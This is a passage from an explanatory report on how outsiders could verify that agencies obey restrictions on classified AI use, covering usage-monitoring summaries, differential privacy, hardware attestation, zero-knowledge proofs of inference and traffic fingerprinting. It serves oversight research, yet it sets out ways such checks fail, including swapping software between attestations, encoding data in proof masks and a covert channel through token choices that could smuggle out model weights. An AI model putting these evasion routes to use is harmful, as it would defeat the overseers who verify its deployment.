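Companies face a similar problem with click farms, which defraud advertisers by having many accounts click on adverts. Each click on its own looks like someone testing a website. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Anthropic uses to look for such patterns. A model summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words). It then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from a single user, and reports on the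 overall pattern, citing examples. Human reviewers judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether an interaction was harmful. The team found it harder to measure the quality of the overall reports.

Other results are less encouraging. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested language models, some using summaries of this kind, as monitors of agents that operate computers, and found the agents hard to monitor. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitors, partly on tasks where a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. The better monitors could usually tell harmful conversations from harmless ones, but all 17 were poor at identifying when the harm began. That weakness matters less to an inspector reading last month's logs than to someone trying to stop a breach as it happens.

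For the city in the example, grouping sessions by analyst wouldn't help much, since 50 searches a month might be normal for one analyst. The checker would have to group them by database or by place. A simple count might work better than a language model. If the log identified every person searched for, the checker could count how many different Americans a unit had looked up and compare the total with previous months. Someone would still have to decide how many people a unit can look up before it counts as "mass" surveillance.

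### Summaries that protect privacy

AI companies also study overall use without reading individual conversations. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system, in which a model extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic. The system groups similar conversations and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. It removes private details and releases only groups above a minimum size. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) compared results from these groups with a direct analysis of conversations. The two methods gave similar results for many questions, such as which occupations use AI most.

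*Urania* (2025) offers a stronger guarantee called differential privacy. The system adds random noise so that including or removing any one conversation hardly changes the probability of any particular result. The probability can change by a factor of at most about e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. In November 2026, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* applied Urania to requests to Nano Banana, Google's image generator. The researchers could not view the images or conversations. The method has limits even for ordinary research, because summaries of groups are often too coarse for detailed statistics (*SHIP*, 2026).

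Differential privacy makes restrictions harder to check, because a system designed to hide any single conversation will also hide a single violation. Even fifty violations among a million sessions would probably be merged into larger groups and missed. Differential privacy also does not protect what an agency most wants to keep secret. A group of 4,000 sessions about one foreign harbour might expose an operation even if it revealed nothing about any analyst's conversation.

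Such summaries are therefore poorly suited to publication, but they could help a cleared committee look for large programmes. If a summary showed 30,000 sessions about the social media posts of people in the United States, the committee could ask an inspector to draw the next sample from those sessions.

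## Hardware attestation and cryptographic proof

A checker who reads a usage log must trust the machines that wrote it, and on a classified network the agency usually controls those machines. Hardware attestation and cryptographic proof could reduce the need for that trust. In attestation, a processor signs a statement about the software it is running. A cryptographic proof lets an agency show that a program gave a certain result on secret data without revealing the data. Engineers have made both work with language models, but the two methods require very different amounts of computation.

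### Remote attestation step by step

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. Remote attestation tells a distant checker what is running inside it. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describes the procedure for a public agency that scores grant applications with a secret model and wants to show that it used the same model for everyone. For an intelligence agency, it would go as follows:

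1. The supplier, the agency and the checker agree on a software package and compute its hash. This hash is the approved value.
2. When the protected environment starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. The result is called the measurement.
3. The checker sends the machine a new random number, called a nonce.
4. The processor signs the measurement and the nonce with a private key that never leaves the chip.
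5. The checker confirms that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the measurement equals the approved value, and that the nonce is the one just sent.

The nonce stops the agency from replaying an old signed statement. On an air-gapped network, somebody has to carry the nonce in, and each one has to arrive when the checker wants a statement. If the checker handed over twelve nonces in January, the agency could collect all twelve signed statements that month and then change the software.

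Attestation is already a commercial product. According to Bicakci, Microsoft runs a language model service inside protected environments and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, software and standing instructions. Bicakci also stresses that the result is narrow, because attestation can show that the approved software processed an application but not that the score was fair.

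### Testing one claim

Suppose an agency claims that only version M of a model, behind filter F, ran on its 64 machines in March.

Attestation supports the part about the model M and the filter F fairly directly. The approved package can contain the filter's code and the hash of M's weights, and block any other weights from loading. It also has to lock the filter's settings, because a measurement that covered the classifiers' code but not their configuration would have missed the setting that switched off Anthropic's classifiers on its contractor platforms.

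It is harder to show that the machines run only the approved software. A measurement describes the software at start-up, so a machine could attest, restart with different software and switch back before the next check. The checker can request attestations at unpredictable times or require a signature for every session. Bicakci proposes a signed record for each grant application that links the hashes of the input to the model version and the output. The checker also needs an inventory of the chips, because otherwise 60 machines could attest correctly while another four ran different software.

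Attestation can also strengthen a usage log. If the approved program writes a numbered entry before it answers any question, an analyst can't use that copy of the model without creating a record, and a deleted entry leaves a gap in the numbers. This works only if the numbering continues after a restart. Such a log is better evidence than an ordinary one, whose completeness depends on trusting the agency.

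A supplier could go further and make the model unusable without its filter. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company, published a sketch in June 2025 of a system in which a machine measures each stage of its start-up and a separate server releases decryption keys only if the measurements match. With encrypted weights, an agency that removed F could no longer run M. But if the supplier controlled the key server, it could stop a military system, which the White House memorandum of June 2026 is meant to prevent. If the agency controlled the server, it could release the keys to any software.

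Even if the whole claim is true, it describes the software, not how analysts used it. They could have used M throughout March to profile Americans in ways that F did not detect.

### What researchers have built and what they have designed

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system built at the University of Cambridge. A company loads its encrypted model into a protected environment and an auditor loads encrypted test questions, and neither sees the other's material. The environment runs the test and publishes a signed score. Users can later confirm that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

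The team tested the design on an Amazon cloud server with the smallest version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The protected environment used ordinary processors instead of AI chips and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor (GPU) without protection. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's summary gives a ratio of 21.7, but that matches the cost of ordinary processors without the protected environment. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into memory, and its accuracy on a general knowledge test was 51.4%, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. They expect that GPUs with built-in protection could bring the extra cost down to about five times.

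On a classified network, a cleared team could use such a system to test filter F on a secret set of surveillance requests. The agency would not learn the requests, so it couldn't tune the filter to them. The public might then see the filter's detection rate, which nobody has published so far. But the design gives each user a new environment with no permanent storage, to protect their prompts. If an agency copied this feature, inspectors would have no records to read unless the agency also added a log.

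Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a more ambitious device that nobody has built. It would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which could read all data and instructions going in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys, including the one it uses to sign claims. The owner could also set it to destroy the AI chip.

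The guarantee processor could enforce rules as well as report on them, for example by ensuring that a model runs only on named devices and only with its safeguards in place. The paper leaves open who would set the rules, from the chip's owner alone to a group of states. If an agency owned the chips and set the rules, it could also drop a usage restriction whenever it wanted. Requiring a second signature, perhaps from a court or an inspector general, would prevent that. The chip could also stop working unless it received an update every few months, a feature the military might object to. For military drones, the researchers concede that it would be very difficult to prevent anyone from swapping out the chip during a conflict. They are confident that some version of the device is feasible, but expect early ones to be less secure.

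Both approaches require everyone to trust certain processors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes to try to avoid this by placing a device on every connection between a group of AI machines and the outside world. The device would hash the contents of all traffic and send only the hashes to the checker, while the operator stored the contents. Later the checker would pick hashes at random, and the operator would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility, where software would check it without showing it to the checker.

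Each side would install its own processors and monitor the other's with passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light so that both sides receive the same signal. Some parts of network messages must contain random numbers, and a dishonest operator could hide information in them, so the two sides would generate these numbers together. Each would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the device would combine the two.

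This approach is useful for verifying usage restrictions mainly because a session missing from the agency's log would still have produced a hash. To hide the session, the agency would have to attribute the hash to something else, such as a software update, and hope that the checker didn't choose it. The researchers calculate that if the operator misreports 0.1% of records, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record. In the earlier example, with 50 violations in a million sessions, the same number of challenges would have only a 15% chance.

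The design also leaves a small hidden channel in the model's answers. Language models can give slightly different answers to the same question, so an operator could choose among them to encode about 0.1 bits per token. At a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, that is about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Forbidden surveillance needs far less capacity. At the same speed per GPU, eight GPUs could send a 10,000-character dossier in under a minute. The researchers think more predictable software could nearly close this channel. So far they have only a software simulation, which handled 39 megabits a second, but they expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

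| Proposal | What exists | What it could show about a classified deployment | Who or what outsiders have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits | Working prototype with a small model | That the model or filter in use passed a given test | The chip or cloud company |
| Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees | Design | That sealed chips ran only approved models with their safeguards | The makers of the enclosure and the guarantee processor, and whoever sets the rules |
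| Traffic fingerprinting | Design and software simulation | That the log accounts for the traffic in and out | Physical guards who ensure that there are no other connections |

### Proving that a classifier found nothing

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. An agency might want to use one to prove that a particular classifier labelled every session in last month's log as allowed.

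The agency would begin with two commitments. It would publish the hash c of the classifier's weights, and the top hash r of a Merkle tree containing the month's N records. Together the hashes fix the weights and records without revealing them. The agency would then prove that it knows weights W and records x₁ to x_N such that

hash(W) = c, tree(x₁, …, x_N) = r, and F(W, xᵢ) = "allowed" for every i from 1 to N,

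where F is the classifier's published procedure. A sound proof system makes it practically impossible to prove this if it is false. The zero-knowledge property means that the proof reveals nothing about W or the records beyond the truth of the statement.

It may seem impossible to check a huge calculation without repeating it, but random tests make this possible. A language model mostly multiplies matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose the agency claims that C is the product of A and B, each with 5,000 rows and columns. Multiplying them again in the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications. The checker can instead choose a random column of numbers r and test whether

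A(Br) = Cr,

which takes only 75 million. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime of about 2.1 billion, a wrong C passes with a probability of at most one in 2.1 billion. The agency must fix C before it learns r, or it could choose an error that the test misses. Proof systems for language models extend this idea to the rest of the calculation, and hide the matrices behind commitments and random masks.

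The agency can derive the random numbers from a hash of its own commitments instead of getting them from the checker, and the hash prevents it from choosing them freely. With this common method, called the Fiat–Shamir transform, the proof requires no message into the classified network, unlike attestation with a nonce.

Buyers should check that a product sold as "zero-knowledge" hides the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) points out that people in the cryptocurrency industry often misapply the term to proofs that are merely short. A short proof can still leak information about a prompt.

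The statement about "every" record would also be impossible to prove for an agency that obeyed every rule, because the classifier will wrongly flag some sessions. Even at the 0.05% rate that Anthropic's best system achieved on ordinary traffic, it would flag 500 in a million permitted sessions. A more realistic statement would be that each record either received the label "allowed" or carries the signature of a cleared reviewer who examined it. The agency could prove this without revealing how many records the reviewer saw.

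The proof would not make the classifier, W, more accurate. If W misses half of all violations, the agency can truthfully prove that W flagged none of the ones it missed. The agency could even commit to a classifier that allows everything. Outsiders would need separate evidence of W's accuracy, such as a score from an attested test. The proof also doesn't cover sessions missing from the log.

### The cost of proofs for large models

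In 2025 these proofs were too slow for regular use. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Another, zkLLM, took 803 seconds for each pass through a model with 13 billion. Even if a classifier needed only one pass per session, a million sessions at zkLLM's speed would have taken about 25 years.

Proving has since become much faster. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which proves that a committed model produced a given reply. The developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. One H100, a high-end AI chip, proves about 110 tokens a second, so 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according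 to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026). Proving still takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model.

| System and model size | Time to prove | Proof size | Whether the proof hides the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds per inference | 0.18 MB | Yes |
| FlashProve, 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 19 MB | Yes |
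| Sable, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds per 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve-Next, 0.6 billion | 450 seconds per response, checking only samples | 8 MB | Designed to, but the mathematical argument is incomplete |

Suppose an agency used a model as large as Llama 4 Maverick to classify a million sessions of 1,024 tokens each. At FlashProve's speed, the proofs would take 108 days on one H100, or about a month on four, which is well within an intelligence agency's budget. If the agency instead had to classify 50 million separate AI agent steps of the same length, it would need about 180 H100s to finish the proofs in a month. A smaller classifier would reduce the computation needed in both cases.

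FlashProve suits this task better than it suits chatbots. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) notes that, by default, FlashProve checks only the one token that follows a passage of text. That would be a serious gap for a long answer, but a classifier can give its label in one token. FlashProve has to replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, because rounding can otherwise vary from run to run. In tests on ordinary text, the whole-number version's most likely next token differed from the original model's in 6.8% to 9.4% of positions. The agency would have to test and use the whole-number version of the classifier, or the labels in its log might not match the ones it could prove.

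Solberg's own system, Sable, can prove a complete answer, including the random sampling used to generate it. A 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, so a million would cost about $64,000. Solberg intends the proofs for open models and for auditors. But they reveal some of the model's internal values, so an agency couldn't safely publish one, though it could show one to a cleared auditor.

Methods that need less computation give a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and lets a checker inspect a sampled path through the model, but the checker sees the weights and values along that path. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes checking random samples of a model's normal operation without converting the calculations to whole numbers. With the default settings, a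 provider could skip just under half of the computation in every response and still pass. Such checks might catch a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but they could miss an agency that breaks a restriction in a single session.

The software could also contain mistakes. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that their protocol is secure. But Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the developers do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The code is public, so a checker can at least examine it before an agency installs it.

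### Six layers of verification

No single device can verify everything about a secret deployment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four questions: whether the declared computations happened as the operator says, whether they followed the rules, whether they account for everything the known data centres did, and whether there are any hidden data centres. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of evidence, which can also be applied to an agency's use of a model.

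| Layer | What it could tell a checker | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which model, filter and code ran | Some versions in use, but not yet secure against a determined state |
| Taps on network cables | Whether traffic between chips matches the declared work | Needs research and new devices |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for the chips' activity | Needs research and separate trusted machines |
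| Whistleblower programmes | Misuse or hidden machines that an employee knows about | Ready, with uncertain results |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Ready, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites or plans | In use, but hard for others to check |

Each layer of verification can fill gaps left by the others. If an agency's attested logs account for 70% of the electricity its AI machines used, an inspector can ask about the rest, and an employee may know the answer. Intelligence gathering is less useful for domestic oversight because the agencies that do it may be the ones under inspection, but an ally could use it to check what an American agency does with shared data.

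Baker and colleagues expect that people could evade the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They also limit their study to operations that use thousands of AI chips for several months, since these are large enough to regulate without intruding on smaller work. An agency, however, could break a surveillance restriction with eight chips in an afternoon. Power readings that would reveal a secret attempt to train a large model might not reveal such a small operation.

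No agency or company appears to have said publicly that a classified AI deployment uses attestation or cryptographic proof to show that it complies with a usage restriction. Neither the court record on Claude Gov nor OpenAI's published account of its safeguards mentions a signed measurement that an outsider could check. Some classified clouds may still use protected processors for ordinary security, and an agency may have a secret system for checking restrictions.

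### Machines that belong to the agency

Most commercial attestation protects a customer from the company that owns the servers. On a classified network, the agency under inspection often owns or controls the servers and can keep the inspector away from them. Researchers with physical access have broken the protections of some processors, and noze reports that Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats its protected H100 chips are meant to withstand. An intelligence agency has the staff and equipment for such attacks, although it would risk a scandal if someone revealed that it had tampered with its own evidence.

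Chip makers also become trusted parties. Anyone with a manufacturer's signing keys could forge an attestation that looked perfect, and a government might obtain those keys through a court order or theft. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same check on chips from several makers, so that outsiders can choose which maker to trust. But this puts secret material on every type of chip, and a flaw in any one of them could expose it. Song also notes that this kind of attestation does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

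A cryptographic proof doesn't depend on trusting the chip, but neither it nor hardware attestation can show what happened on a machine outside the system. The agency could run M elsewhere without F if it ever held an unencrypted copy of the weights, or it could download an open model and use that instead. Encrypting the weights for particular devices, as Petrie and colleagues propose, addresses the copying of M, but no restriction built into M can govern a different model.

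Hardware attestation covers only the machines that use it, which limits how much even a perfect proof should raise an outsider's confidence that an agency complies with a restriction. Suppose half of the agencies that violate a restriction would do so on unattested machines, and the system always catches the other half. An outsider who was 80% confident that an agency complied should then be 89% confident after seeing a valid proof. To become much more confident, the outsider needs evidence about the unattested machines, which has to come from inspectors, staff or purchasing records.

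### Getting a proof out of a classified network

Before anything leaves a classified network for the public, a reviewer has to confirm that it contains no secrets. The reviewer can read a report and black out names, but a 19-megabyte cryptographic proof looks like random numbers. The reviewer therefore has to trust that the program that produced the proof hides the data, and that nobody altered the program.

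Zero-knowledge proofs make this harder because they need random masks. A spy inside the agency could choose the masks to encode a stolen document, and the proof might still pass every mathematical check. One possible remedy is to adapt the joint random numbers in Cankaya and colleagues' design. If the agency's security office and the checker both contributed to the masks, and a separate machine confirmed that the program had used them, no one person could choose them.

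The timing and size of a proof can also reveal information. Song requires that a proof's size, its arrival time and any failure to produce it not depend on secrets. *NanoZK* (2026) shows that proofs for parts of a small model can have a constant size, about 3.5 kilobytes whatever the part's dimensions. These systems protect commercial secrets, but an agency has the same problem. A proof after every session would reveal how heavily analysts use the model, and so would a monthly proof that took longer after busy months.

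| Form of release | What outsiders can check themselves | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A proof after each session | Every logged session | How often and when analysts use the model |
| One proof of constant size on a fixed date | The month's whole log | Whether the statement held |
| A signed yes or no on a fixed date | Only who signed it | Whether the statement held |

For a monthly proof, the agency could hide its usage volume by filling the tree with dummy records, but it would then have to prove a full tree every month. It would also have to set the tree's capacity above the usage in its busiest month, or a crisis could force it to leave out sessions or announce a larger limit.

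A monthly proof would also have to be much smaller than today's systems allow. A million FlashProve proofs would take up about 19 terabytes. Cryptographers can use recursion to compress many proofs into one, by proving that a computer has checked them all. Solberg has built only some of the components needed to do this for Sable.

Until that works, a cleared checker could verify the proofs inside the network and release only a signed yes or no. Twelve such answers a year would reveal at most 12 bits, or about 19 if a missing answer counts as a third possibility. An agency would probably accept this form most readily. Outsiders would again depend on a person with a clearance, but that person's task would be much simpler than judging prompts. The checker would run a published program on stored files, and a second cleared person could rerun it and should get the same answer.

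The agency and the checker would also have to agree on how to count a failure of the program. If every failure counts as a "no", the checker can't tell a broken server from mass surveillance. If the agency may report a technical fault instead, it could claim one in any month when the true answer is "no". They could allow one fault a year and treat any further fault as a "no".
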